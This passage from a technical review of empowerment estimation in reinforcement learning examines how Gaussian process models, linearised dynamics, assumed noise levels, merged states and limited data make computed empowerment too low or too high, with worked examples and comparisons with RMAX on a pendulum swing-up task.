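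The kernel can also let the agent generalize from its data to unexplored regions. Jung and Stone (2012), in *Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration*, use a kernel that adds a constant to the covariance, which amounts to assuming that an action has some average effect everywhere. If that constant is 1 in the example above, the agent computes an empowerment of about 0.11 bits arbitrarily far from its data. In this case the agent is right to expect some control, but its estimate is still far too low.

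Fitting the length scale matters more in practice. Jung and Stone show this with the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car's acceleration depends on its position but not on its velocity. The fitted processes captured this, so their predictions had little uncertainty even at velocities the car had never reached. With a long enough length scale, the agent on the line would also compute an empowerment of nearly 1 bit well away from position 0.

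The same generalisation can produce confident errors. Jung and colleagues decided against using a Gaussian process to learn a cost function that is flat except in a small region around the goal. All the early data would come from the flat part, so the fitted process would confidently predict that the function is flat everywhere. Dynamics can have this shape too. If a lever does nothing except in one corner of a room, a process fitted to data from the rest of the room may confidently predict that it does nothing in the corner either. The computed empowerment there would be too low, and a correction based on the variance wouldn't help because the variance would also be low.

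### Forecasting with the mean alone

The Gaussian processes predict one step, but the pendulum agent needs to look three steps ahead. A full forecast would average over every state the agent might pass through on the way, and this integral has no closed form. Jung and colleagues instead predict the first step, keep only the mean, predict the second step as if the agent were certain to be at that mean, and do the same for the third. The final forecast is the last one-step prediction, with its variance.

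They acknowledge that this tends to underestimate the variance and shifts the mean slightly, but they consider the error negligible over horizons of three to five steps. Whether the error is negligible depends on the system and on how much the agent has learned.

Suppose an agent moves along a line in three steps. Each step moves it by the value of its command plus independent noise of variance 1, and the mean square of each command is at most 1. The agent does best by sending the same command three times, because the effects add up to a signal with variance 9. The accumulated noise has variance 3, so the true empowerment is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+9/3)$, or 1 bit. The mean-only forecast includes only the last step's noise and gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+9/1)$, or 1.66 bits.

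Over several steps, uncertainty about the dynamics can add more variance than independent noise does. Suppose nearly all of the one-step variance comes from a constant drift that the agent doesn't know. The drift pushes the agent the same way at every step, so after three steps it contributes a variance of 9, whereas independent noise would contribute 3. The averaged model then has a capacity of about 0.5 bits, while the mean-only forecast still gives 1.66. Here the mean-only shortcut partly undoes the effect of averaging, because a constant drift doesn't reduce the agent's true control.

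The problem is worse in unstable systems. When the pendulum is nearly upright, gravity pulls it away from the vertical, and under Jung and colleagues' settings a small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.9 in each 0.2-second step. The variance from the first step therefore grows about 12-fold by the end of the third. If each step adds the same amount of variance, the total in the unstable direction is about 17 times what the mean-only forecast gives. The forecast does include the growth in the effects of the agent's own early commands, because those effects change the mean. It therefore overestimates empowerment especially in unstable states. The omitted variance matters early in learning, but may be negligible once the model is accurate.

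A mean-only forecast also discards the uncertainty from earlier steps. If the first step of a sequence is very uncertain but its predicted mean lies in a well-explored region, the final prediction will be narrow. The agent will then treat the outcome of that sequence as distinct from the others, even though the true outcome is very uncertain.

Jung and colleagues mention that one could instead estimate the full integral by sampling or use an analytical approximation that carries the uncertainty forward. Some current planners keep more of this uncertainty. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) uses an ensemble of models trained on the same task and combines their predictions into one Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the whole set, so the forecast widens when the models disagree.

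### The optimism formula

Without a correction, an empowerment maximiser with this kind of model would tend to stay near its data. Jung and colleagues correct for this with optimism in the face of uncertainty, a reinforcement learning principle of treating an uncertain option as if it might be as good as possible. Empowerment cannot exceed $\log N$ in any state, where $N$ is the number of action sequences, so they use this bound as the optimistic value.

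For each possible next action $a$, the agent predicts the state it would reach and computes that state's empowerment, $c_a$. It then adjusts the score:

$$\tilde c_a = c_a + u_a\,(\log N - c_a), \qquad u_a = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_a(x) - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha}$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_a(x)$ is the sum of the predicted variances of the state variables after one step. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest values the trace can take, so $u_a$ runs from 0 for the most certain possible prediction to 1 for the least certain. The agent takes the action with the highest adjusted score.

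With 125 sequences, the upper bound is $\log 125$, or 4.83 nats. If the predicted next state has a computed empowerment of 2.0 nats and the uncertainty is halfway between its limits, the adjusted score is 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.83, or 3.41 nats. The correction raises the effective number of outcomes from about 7 to about 30. The agent would prefer this action to one that leads with certainty to a state with an empowerment of 3.0 nats. The two actions would score equally at an uncertainty of about 35%.

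The bound $\log N$ is often far above the empowerment the environment allows, since many sequences end in the same place. In the 10 by 10 maze described earlier, five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, which gives a bound of 11.6 bits, but the best cell has 5.52 bits. An agent using the formula would value an entirely unknown step at more than twice the best cell. The strength of the push to explore also depends on the horizon, because each further step of lookahead raises the bound by the logarithm of the number of actions, even if the step gives the agent no new options.

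The trace also depends on units, because it adds the variance of an angle to the variance of an angular velocity. Measuring time in milliseconds would change which actions count as uncertain. Jung and Stone avoid this in their own work by normalising the uncertainty of each variable and taking the largest.

A more basic limitation is that $u_a$ measures uncertainty about where the next action leads, while the low empowerment estimate comes from uncertainty about what the agent's actions would do once it got there. The table shows how the formula treats four cases, again with 125 sequences, assuming that computed empowerment is 3.0 nats at a well-explored destination and zero at an unexplored one.

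| Next step | Destination | Computed (nats) | Adjusted (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Well explored | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Certain | Unexplored | 0 | 0 |
| Half-maximal uncertainty | Well explored | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| Half-maximal uncertainty | Unexplored | 0 | 2.41 |

An agent that is certain a step will take it through a doorway, but has no idea what it could do on the other side, gives the doorway a score of zero. The correction therefore has no effect where the underestimate is most severe. When two steps are equally uncertain, the agent prefers the one that seems to lead back to familiar ground.

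This may not matter much in a smooth system, because neighbouring states have similar uncertainty. An agent at the edge of its data will usually be unsure of both the next step and what lies beyond it. The problem is more likely to matter when a single step can carry the agent much further than its model's length scale, or when the agent has tried only some of its actions. For example, an agent may know well what full torque to the left does, both in its current state and in the state it would reach, but never have tried full torque to the right in either. The step to the left then gets no bonus, even if the agent knows little about its options afterwards.

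In the same step, the agent also evaluates empowerment at the mean predicted next state instead of averaging over the states it might reach, as Salge and colleagues recommend. Jung and colleagues say that this simplification made no difference to their results.

### The pendulum experiment

The learning experiment uses a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m. Its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Every 500 steps, the simulation returns the pendulum to hanging straight down and starts a new episode. The agent refits its Gaussian processes after every 10 new samples. Its only goal is its adjusted empowerment score.

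For comparison, Jung and colleagues ran RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that assumes the maximum reward for anything it hasn't yet tried. RMAX did have a goal, set by a penalty of 1 for every step outside a small region around the upright, motionless position and almost no penalty inside it. It learned both the dynamics and the penalty on grids that ranged from coarse to fine.

| Method | Episodes until behaviour was steady | Steps |
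|---|---|---|
| Empowerment with Gaussian processes | 3 | 1,500 |
| RMAX, grid of 25 | 23 | 11,500 |
| RMAX, grid of 50 | 60 | 30,000 |
| RMAX, grid of 75 | 117 | 58,500 |
| RMAX, grid of 100 | 165 | 82,500 |

The empowerment maximiser reached the upright region after about 250 steps, halfway through its first episode. RMAX took more than ten times as long because it had to try every action in nearly every grid cell.

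RMAX eventually reached a lower cost than the empowerment maximiser, about 56 per episode against 78. In slides on the same work, Jung and colleagues give figures between 53 and 64 for RMAX, depending on the grid. Almost all of the cost comes from steps outside the target region, so the empowerment maximiser spent roughly 20 more steps per episode outside it, or about four simulated seconds. This is a good result, since RMAX was minimising the cost and the empowerment maximiser had no information about it.

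The experiment shows that an agent can learn a model from scratch, compute empowerment from it and swing the pendulum up within a few hundred steps. It is much weaker evidence that empowerment is a better guide to exploration than RMAX, because the two methods differed in other ways. The empowerment agent used Gaussian processes, which generalise from a few samples to the whole state space, while RMAX used a grid, which doesn't generalise between cells. RMAX also had to find and learn the cost, while empowerment can be computed from the dynamics alone.

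Jung and Stone's paper helps separate these factors. They built a version of RMAX that learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes and knows the reward in advance, and tested it on four problems, including a pendulum with the same five torques. It learned very quickly, and performed nearly the same with the exploration bonus switched off. Another version, which used the Gaussian processes for prediction but counted visited grid cells to measure uncertainty, explored more and learned somewhat more slowly. So most of the speed seems to have come from the model's ability to generalise. The same is probably true of the empowerment experiment.

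Jung and colleagues report no run of the empowerment maximiser without the optimism correction, so it is unclear whether the correction was necessary. Jung and Stone's result might suggest that it made little difference, though that may not carry over to empowerment. Their agent had a known reward that improved steadily towards the upright position, so it had a reason to go there even without a bonus. An uncorrected empowerment maximiser has the opposite incentive, since its score falls as it leaves its data, so the correction could matter much more.

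The experiment also measured behaviour rather than the accuracy of the empowerment estimate. The slides show a map of three-step empowerment across the state space, computed from a learned model, beside the optimal value function for the swing-up task. The two have a similar overall shape, but comparing the map with one computed from the true dynamics would have tested the estimate more directly. *Scaling Empowered Agents* comes closer to this by comparing two more recent estimators with a linearised calculation, which puts the pendulum's highest empowerment at the upright position. Only one estimator reproduced that peak, and each was trained only once.

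### Later work with Gaussian processes

Few later papers seem to have built directly on the combination of Gaussian processes and empowerment, and computation time is one likely reason. According to Salge and colleagues, all of Jung's applications had to be computed off-line, which ruled the method out for robots. Salge, Glackin and Polani had already proposed a faster approximation in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* (2012). They model the next state as a linear function of a continuous action plus Gaussian noise, and show how to fit the linear part by regression on samples.

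In their 2013 review they suggest taking the noise covariance in this approximation directly from a Gaussian process. For a single variable, the empowerment would be

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{N+\sigma^2(x)}\right)$$

where $g$ is the effect per unit of action, $P$ is the power limit on actions, $N$ is the transition noise and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the model's uncertainty. This is quick to compute but still counts ignorance as noise. With the gain, power and noise of the earlier radio example, a model uncertainty of $\sigma^2 = 0.9$ cuts the figure from 1.73 bits to 0.5.

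Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, also considered Jung's method too computationally demanding to use on a running robot. They replaced the Gaussian processes with neural networks that output the means and variances of the Gaussian predictions, and they replaced the sampling with closed-form formulas. They tested this on a pendulum with known dynamics and left learning the model to future work. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) then used dynamics learned from raw data.

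Recent empowerment methods put less weight on representing model uncertainty. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses neural networks that output a heavy-tailed distribution over next states, and explicitly prioritizes fast computation over model accuracy. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) take the dynamics as given and add a small amount of noise to keep the capacity finite.

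Gaussian processes are still used to learn dynamics in control, though. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) uses one process per state variable, and each takes the state and action together as input. In such a model, trying one torque also reduces uncertainty about similar torques, which isn't possible with Jung and colleagues' separate processes. An empowerment maximiser built on it would need fewer trials to correct its initial underestimate of empowerment.

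## Models of the wrong form: linearised dynamics, assumed noise and merged states

More data can correct an underestimate caused by ignorance, but not an error caused by a misspecified model. Most empowerment calculations in continuous worlds fix the noise level in advance, treat the dynamics as linear or merge some states that behave differently, usually because the calculation would otherwise be impossible or very slow.

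### The assumed noise level

In a continuous world without noise, empowerment is usually infinite. For example, if an agent can choose any number between 0 and 1, and the next state is exactly that number, the agent can store a message of any length in the digits. Salge and colleagues point out that with a finite set of $N$ action sequences, a noiseless simulation will typically reach the upper bound of $\log N$, which makes the figure meaningless. No two sequences end in exactly the same place, so every sequence counts as a separate option.

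Researchers therefore add Gaussian noise to the outcomes of deterministic simulations. Jung and colleagues interpret this noise as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. The size of the noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. The table compares a state where two actions lead to outcomes 1 unit apart with one where the outcomes are 0.2 units apart.

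| Standard deviation of assumed noise | Outcomes 1 apart (bits) | Outcomes 0.2 apart (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |

With the least noise, both states get the maximum score, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. With the most noise, both scores are close to zero, and sampling error in a Monte Carlo estimate could easily hide the difference. Only the middle setting clearly shows that the agent has more control in the first state.

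Jung and colleagues describe both failures. They say the right noise level depends on the lookahead and the simulation's step size, and that they knew no better way to choose these settings than trial and error on each task. They used a noise variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and 0.001 for the bicycle. For the bicycle's roll angle, that is a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees, and a lean of 12 degrees counts as a fall. They also used the same variance for angles and angular velocities, so the relative importance of the two depends on the units.

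The right noise setting cannot be learned from data in a noiseless simulator, because there is no noise to measure. On a physical robot, an engineer could measure the noise in the sensors and motors. The noise level would then be a property of the robot, and the robot's true empowerment would be finite and well defined.

Empowerment also depends on where the noise enters. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, note that the dynamics amplify process noise along with the agent's actions. Suppose that in some state the dynamics multiply both the agent's push, with variance 1, and the process noise, with variance 0.1, by a factor $k$. Empowerment is then 1.73 bits whether $k$ is 1 or 10. If the sensor adds noise of variance 1 after the amplification, empowerment is 0.47 bits when $k$ is 1 and 1.67 bits when $k$ is 10. Tiomkin and colleagues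 therefore consider observation noise essential for comparing states.

In a world with several agents, part of the noise can represent the other agents' actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) computes each agent's empowerment as if the others acted at random. The method adjusts the spread of every agent's random actions until no agent could gain empowerment by changing its own. But when an agent chooses its next move, it assumes that the others do nothing. An agent that could predict its neighbours' actions would have more empowerment than this calculation gives it, because it could subtract their effects from what it observes.

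### The quasi-linear Gaussian method

Even with a suitable noise level, Monte Carlo estimates are slow. The faster approximation that Salge and colleagues proposed in 2012 uses a linear model instead:

$$S = TA + Z$$

Here $A$ lists the agent's commands over the whole horizon, $S$ is the final state, and $Z$ is Gaussian noise that doesn't depend on the commands. The matrix $T$ describes how much each state variable changes per unit of each command. A constant term would shift all outcomes equally, so the formula can leave it out. The calculation has three steps:

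1. Rescale the state variables so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction.
2. Factor the rescaled matrix as $T = U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular-value decomposition. The matrices $U$ and $V$ only rotate, while $\Sigma$ contains the singular values $\sigma_i$ on its diagonal. This splits the problem into independent channels. Each carries one combination of commands to one combination of state variables, with gain $\sigma_i$.
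3. Divide the power limit $P$ among the channels to get the most information:

$$C = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\sigma_i^2P_i\right)$$

The best division of power is $P_i = \max(0,\; \mu - 1/\sigma_i^2)$, where $\mu$ is set so that the powers add up to $P$. This rule is called water-filling because the power is divided like water poured into a vessel whose floor has height $1/\sigma_i^2$ under channel $i$. The strongest channels have the lowest floor and fill first, so a weak channel gets no power until the level $\mu$ rises above its floor.

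The 2012 paper prints $\sigma_i$ where it should have $\sigma_i^2$. A gain of $\sigma$ multiplies a signal's variance by $\sigma^2$, and the determinant formula that Shah and colleagues use also gives the square.

Salge and colleagues report that mapping the pendulum's empowerment more than two steps ahead took days with Monte Carlo methods and less than a second with the linear method.

### How well it works on the pendulum

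To find $T$, Salge and colleagues start from the pendulum's equations of motion. Over three time steps, only one term is non-linear in the commands, and it contains the sine of an angle that the first command affects. They replace this term with its tangent line at zero command. If the command moves the angle by 0.5 radians from the vertical, the tangent line overstates the sine by 4%, and at 1.5 radians by 50%.

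The approximation therefore gets worse with stronger commands and longer time steps, since both move the pendulum further. At a time step of 1.5 seconds, fine ripples appeared in the empowerment map and seemed to harm control. With very short steps, however, the map depended on little more than the current angle, and in the worst case the agent pushed the pendulum up to the point where gravity balanced the motor and got stuck there.

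Salge and colleagues varied both the time step and the power limit from 0.1 to 1.5. Depending on the combination, the pendulum came to rest at the top, kept swinging or never left the bottom. At every power level, the pendulum reached the top with at least one time step, so the failures came from the computed empowerment and not from a motor that was too weak.

Tiomkin and colleagues remove part of this error by separating the step size from the horizon. They look half a second ahead in steps of one millisecond, and find that the pendulum's maximum empowerment converges as the steps shrink. They still linearise the dynamics around zero command, so their method assumes weak commands.

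Salge and colleagues also compared their maps with those from Jung's Monte Carlo method. Most of the peaks and troughs coincided. Both maps showed low empowerment at the bottom and high empowerment at the top, with a ridge of high values leading up to it. Agents that followed the two maps also moved in similar ways. Salge and colleagues compared the maps only by eye, because the settings of the two methods don't correspond. One used steps of 0.2 seconds, while the other used steps of 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and a varying power limit.

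Empowerment values in one of the linear maps that guided the pendulum to the top ranged only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits, so the agent's success depended on roughly correct ranking of states that differed by at most 0.13 bits, not on the overall level. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that linearisation does little harm to the ranking of states for a weak, smooth system. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both methods assumed Gaussian noise and there was no true value to compare them with.

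### How the power limit reverses a ranking

Suppose state X has two channels with gains of 3 and 0.5, and state Y has two channels, each with a gain of 2. The noise variance is 1.

| Power limit $P$ | State X (bits) | State Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 3.46 |

State X is better when the power limit is low, because the strongest channel matters most. As the limit rises, adding power to the same channel brings diminishing returns, and state Y benefits from its second good channel. The two states are equal at a power limit of 1.25. In state X, the weak channel gets no power until the limit exceeds 3.89.

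The same thing happened with the pendulum. At a time step of 0.7 seconds, raising the power limit created a new ridge of high empowerment around the bottom position, and the agent stayed there. This isn't necessarily a mistake. Salge and colleagues suggest that a strong agent doesn't have to leave the bottom because it can reach everything it needs from there.

The ranking is wrong if the limit on commands doesn't match what the agent can do. Limiting their mean square is convenient but unrealistic for most robots, because it allows occasional very large commands, whereas a real motor has a hard maximum. Salge and colleagues considered hard limits more realistic, but in 2013 they knew of no way to compute the capacity directly with such limits and correlated noise.

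The assumed noise can reverse the ranking in the same way, because only the ratio of power to noise affects the result. Cutting the noise variance to a fifth while keeping the power limit at 1 gives the figures in the bottom row of the table. An arbitrary noise level can therefore determine which of two states an agent prefers.

### Sudden changes that a linear model misses

Empowerment is useful partly because it picks out places where an agent gains a new option, such as an object it can push. A linear model tends to smooth these away. For example, a latch might move by 1 unit if the agent pushes a lever with a force above 0.9, and otherwise not move. Pushes can range from −1 to 1 with a mean square of at most 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. By pushing at full force half the time, the agent gets almost exactly 1 bit of empowerment.

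The tangent at zero push is flat, so the linear method gives zero empowerment. A straight line fitted to evenly spread pushes models the sudden click as a weak, gradual response, with a slope of about 0.14 and an empowerment of 0.51 bits.

Obstacles can cause the opposite error. Suppose an agent is in a gap only 0.02 units wider than itself, with a command power limit of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The tangent describes the effect of tiny commands, which the walls don't block, so the computed empowerment is 1.73 bits, the same as on an open floor. The true value is almost zero. Salge and colleagues warned in 2012 that collisions could make the error uncontrollably large, and suggested combining several linear models.

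More recent work tries to improve the linear model by changing the point around which it is built or the space in which it is built. Chung and colleagues linearise around the agent's planned commands instead of around zero. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, their controller recovered from a fall and settled into a stable crouch. With the standard method, the empowerment values were very noisy and fell to a low level. Their controller also searches over whole command sequences, whereas the standard one follows the gradient of empowerment, so the test doesn't show how much the new linearisation helped.

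*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) instead learns a new representation of the state in which a linear Gaussian model can apply, even if the original dynamics don't fit one. This makes the model more flexible in form but more dependent on data. *Scaling Empowered Agents* notes that the method needs enough examples of action sequences in regions of high empowerment. The noise problem returns if the noise level in the new representation is fixed, because stretching the representation would then make outcomes easier to distinguish and so raise the estimate.

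### Merged states

A model can also treat different states as the same, most simply by sorting outcomes into bins. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with a model that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, the agent can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it computes 1 bit for the choice between left and right. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it computes 0 bits, although it has just as much control there.

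Merging outcomes can only lower the empowerment estimate for a given starting state, but it lowers the estimate more for some states than for others. Salge and colleagues saw this effect on the pendulum. When they binned outcomes by angle alone, the one-step empowerment map was little more than a sine wave. When they added 20 speed bins, it resembled the Monte Carlo map. Binning causes no error if the bins match what the agent's sensors can distinguish.

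Merging starting states can make the empowerment estimate too low in one state and too high in another. Suppose a lever moves a crane only when the power is on, which is half the time. If the model merges the power-on and power-off states, pulling the lever appears to move the crane at random, half the time. The computed empowerment is then 0.32 bits in both states, but the true values are 1 bit with the power on and zero with it off.

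The merged figure is below the two states' average of 0.5 bits because mutual information is convex in the channel probabilities. But it is too high for the state with the power off, and the agent has no reason to prefer having the power on. More data would only make its estimate of the 50% success rate more precise.

Klyubin and colleagues measured this effect in 2008 on an AIBO, a Sony robot dog. The robot lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds. After each tilt, an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. At intervals, the researchers placed a book in front of the robot for 100 actions. The same tilt produced different readings with and without the book, so a model that did not account for the book mixed two different relationships between action and reading.

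They calculated empowerment with many choices of bins for the tilts and readings. The estimates ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits when the model left out the book, and from 0.61 to 2.15 bits when it included whether the book was there. The two minimums differ by only about 0.1 bits, as do the two maximums, though the values compared may come from different choices of bins. Changing the bins changed the estimate by about 1.5 bits, so the choice of bins mattered far more than the book in this experiment.

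Klyubin and colleagues then gave the model a two-state memory, which it updated from the robot's own actions and sensor readings. They used an evolutionary search to look for the update rule that raised empowerment most, with a penalty for rules that made the memory depend on the robot's choice of action. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find a rule that recovered most of that difference. The robot's actions and sensor readings thus contained enough information to separate the two situations, but the model needed room to represent the difference.

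### The direction of each error

An error that changed every state's value by the same amount wouldn't affect where an agent goes. None of these errors is that uniform.

| Error | Effect on computed empowerment | Effect on the ranking of states |
|---|---|---|
| Noise set too low | Raises it, up to $\log N$ for $N$ action sequences | Creates ties, and can reverse the order |
| Noise set too high | Lowers it towards zero | Hides differences, and can reverse the order |
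| Power limit too high or too low | Raises or lowers it | Can reverse the order |
| Tangent at zero command | Raises it near obstacles, lowers it where only a strong command has an effect | Favours cramped places over places with new options |
| Outcomes merged into coarse bins | Lowers it | Favours states near the edge of a bin |
| Starting states merged | Lowers the average, but can raise it for states with little control | Makes all the merged states equal |

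## How limited data and neural models overstate control

Even a model with the right form can overstate an agent's control, because the agent fits it to a limited number of random outcomes. Suppose a room has two buttons and two doors, and pressing either button opens one of the doors at random. True empowerment is zero. If the agent presses each button once and estimates the probabilities from the counts, half the time it sees two different doors open and computes 1 bit of empowerment, which would mean perfect control. Otherwise it sees the same door open twice and computes zero. The average estimate is 0.5 bits. It falls to 0.29 bits with two presses of each button and to about 0.04 with ten.

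### Why the errors don't cancel

Counting gives the right probabilities on average, so one might expect the errors in the capacity to average out too. They don't, because capacity is a convex function of the channel:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[C(\hat p)] \;\ge\; C(\mathbb{E}[\hat p]) \;=\; C(p)$$

The inequality that made the averaged model's figure low makes this estimate high on average, because the truth is now the average and the agent computes the capacity of one fitted table scattered around it. If two rows of the true table are identical, chance can only make them look more different.

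The inequality has an effect only when outcomes are random. In a deterministic room, pressing each button once gives the exact table, so the plug-in estimate is correct from then on.

Smoothing the counts reduces the bias, but it can also make the agent underestimate control it has. Suppose the agent starts its tally as if it had already seen each button open each door once. After one press of each button in the random room, it computes at most 0.08 bits and 0.04 on average, compared with an average of 0.5 from plain counting. If each button instead always opens its own door, plain counting gives the correct 1 bit after one press of each, and the smoothed table gives 0.08. The agent can't tell the two rooms apart from two presses, so any rule that corrects the estimate in one room will make it wrong in the other.

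### The size of the bias

For larger tables there is a simple approximation. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives it from a classical result that an entropy estimated by counting is too low by about $(k-1)/(2N)$ nats, for $k$ categories and $N$ samples. Mutual information is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the outcomes minus their joint entropy. The joint table has by far the most cells, so its entropy is the most underestimated, and subtracting it leaves a net bias of

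$$\frac{(|A|-1)(|S|-1)}{2N}$$

nats, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and outcomes. The formula assumes that every outcome is possible after every action. In one of Bâ's examples, the two variables are a driver's age class and the severity of the driver's insurance claims. Their true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, and with 100 samples the bias is 0.03, about three times as much.

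The table shows the formula's results for actions that have no effect. The right-hand column gives exact values for equally likely outcomes, with the same number of trials for each action sequence and all sequences weighted equally.

| Action sequences | Outcomes | Samples | Formula (nats) | Exact average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 125 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
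| 125 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The middle row matches the size of the problem that Jung and colleagues' pendulum agent would face if it counted outcomes in ten bins. A thousand samples gives only eight trials per sequence, which produces 0.94 bits of false control, over a quarter of the maximum for ten outcomes. Blahut–Arimoto then shifts weight towards the sequences whose eight outcomes happened to look most distinctive, which raises the computed empowerment further.

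Subtracting the formula's value from the middle row would still leave 0.09 nats of control that doesn't exist. Paninski (2003) warns more generally that when data are scarce, information estimates are probably biased even after a standard correction, and the usual confidence intervals drastically understate the error.

Security researchers have found the same problem in a real channel. In *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha tested a remailer, a server that shuffles messages so that an observer can't link senders to recipients. The input was the order in which three messages arrived and the output was the order in which they left, with six possibilities each. Blahut–Arimoto on the observed frequencies gave a capacity of 0.023 bits, but they cautioned that this was not evidence of a leak. The proportions they report correspond to about 1,000 runs,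 for which the formula predicts 0.018 bits from sampling noise alone. They suggest that an estimate is accurate only when there are far more samples than inputs times outputs. The middle row of the table falls far short of this, with 1,000 samples for 1,250 input–output pairs.

The bias is larger when a state can lead to more outcomes and when the agent has rarely acted there. An agent that learns its model by counting outcomes will tend to rate a noisy, little-visited state as more empowered than an equally powerless one it knows well. This is a second way computed empowerment can rise and then fall as the agent learns, since a state that scored zero before any visits may score too high after a few.

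### A linear model with nothing to find

Linear-Gaussian models also produce false control, even though they have no cells to count. Suppose an agent has ten command values and ten state variables, and its commands have no effect, so the true matrix $T$ is zero. The noise in each state variable has variance 1. If the agent records 100 transitions with random commands of variance 1 and fits $T$ by least squares, each fitted entry is off by about 0.1.

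Errors of 0.1 look harmless one at a time. The trouble is that the singular-value decomposition picks out the combination of commands for which they line up. For a large matrix of independent errors, the largest singular value is approximately

$$\sigma_{\max} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d_A}+\sqrt{d_S}}{\sqrt N}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_S$ are the numbers of commands and state variables. Here that is about 0.63. With a power limit of 10, this channel alone yields $\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.63^2\times 10)$, or about 1.2 bits.

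| Samples | Largest fitted singular value | Computed from that channel at power 10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

For a matrix as small as 10 by 10, the largest value is usually a little below 0.63, but water-filling also uses the next few channels, and the total is typically about 1.3 bits.

Maximising over action distributions accounts for much of this. *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering* (2015) gives the bias of estimated mutual information between Gaussian vectors as $d_Ad_S/(2N)$, which is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, in this example. That figure applies if the agent keeps sending commands like those it trained on, which had a total power of 10 spread evenly over ten directions. The capacity calculation puts the same power into the few directions where the fitted errors are largest, which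 nearly doubles the false control. It also relies on the model's predictions for stronger commands in those directions than the data usually contained.

Convexity does not guarantee an upward bias here, because averaging fitted gains is not the same as averaging channels. For a single command and a single state variable with noise variance 1, the empowerment estimate is too high on average when $g^2P$ is below 1, where $g$ is the true gain and $P$ is the power, and slightly too low above that. With 100 samples and a power of 10, the bias is about +0.06 bits when the true gain is zero and −0.005 bits when it is 1. Scarce data therefore mainly inflate the estimates for states where the agent has little control, which shrinks the differences between states that an empowerment maximiser relies on.

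### Latent-GCE

The Latent-GCE method (for "latent Gaussian channel empowerment") applies this calculation to systems with unknown dynamics. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, a neural network takes the current state and outputs a matrix $G(s)$. Multiplying it by a sequence of commands should give the state at the end of the sequence. For images and more complex bodies, further networks encode the observations and command sequences into shorter lists of numbers, where the relation between commands and final state can be linear. Training minimises the error in the predicted final state plus the error in reconstructing the original inputs from their encodings. The method then takes the singular values of $G(s)$ and computes the capacity by water-filling.

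The paper's abstract calls this estimator unbiased. This is fair compared with variational bounds, which fall short of the true value even for a known channel, because water-filling is exact for a known matrix. But the estimator is biased when the matrix is fitted to data, as the zero-effect example shows. Because the network pools data from neighbouring states, the relevant sample size is the number of transitions near enough to a state to inform its matrix.

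The capacity formula also does not depend on how well the matrix fits, because it uses a fixed noise level and leaves out the prediction errors that remain after training. If two states have the same matrix, they get the same score even when the network predicts well in one and badly in the other. Jung and colleagues' Gaussian processes would have made wider predictions in the poorly predicted state, which would have lowered its score.

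The published formula uses $\sigma$ where it should use $\sigma^2$, the same error that appeared in Salge and colleagues' 2012 paper. Code that followed it literally would exaggerate weak channels most, since $\sigma$ is larger than $\sigma^2$ when both are below 1. In the example with 100 samples, the strongest channel would rise from 1.2 to 1.4 bits.

The regression, as printed, also has no constant term, so the matrix is fitted to the entire final state, including the part that does not depend on the agent's actions. This causes no lasting error if the training commands average zero in every state. But the data come from the policy the agent is learning, which tends to favour particular commands in particular states. Suppose that in some state the policy sends commands with mean 1 and variance 0.1, and the next state is 1 on average whatever the command. The best fit through the origin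 has a gain of 0.91. At a power of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the computed empowerment is 0.43 bits, although the true value is zero. For the simplest systems, the method uses states and commands without encoding them, so no encoder could supply the missing constant.

### The variational bound

Most other neural methods train a second network, a decoder, to guess the agent's action from the states before and after it, instead of computing the capacity of a fitted channel. If the decoder guesses well, the action must have affected the outcome.

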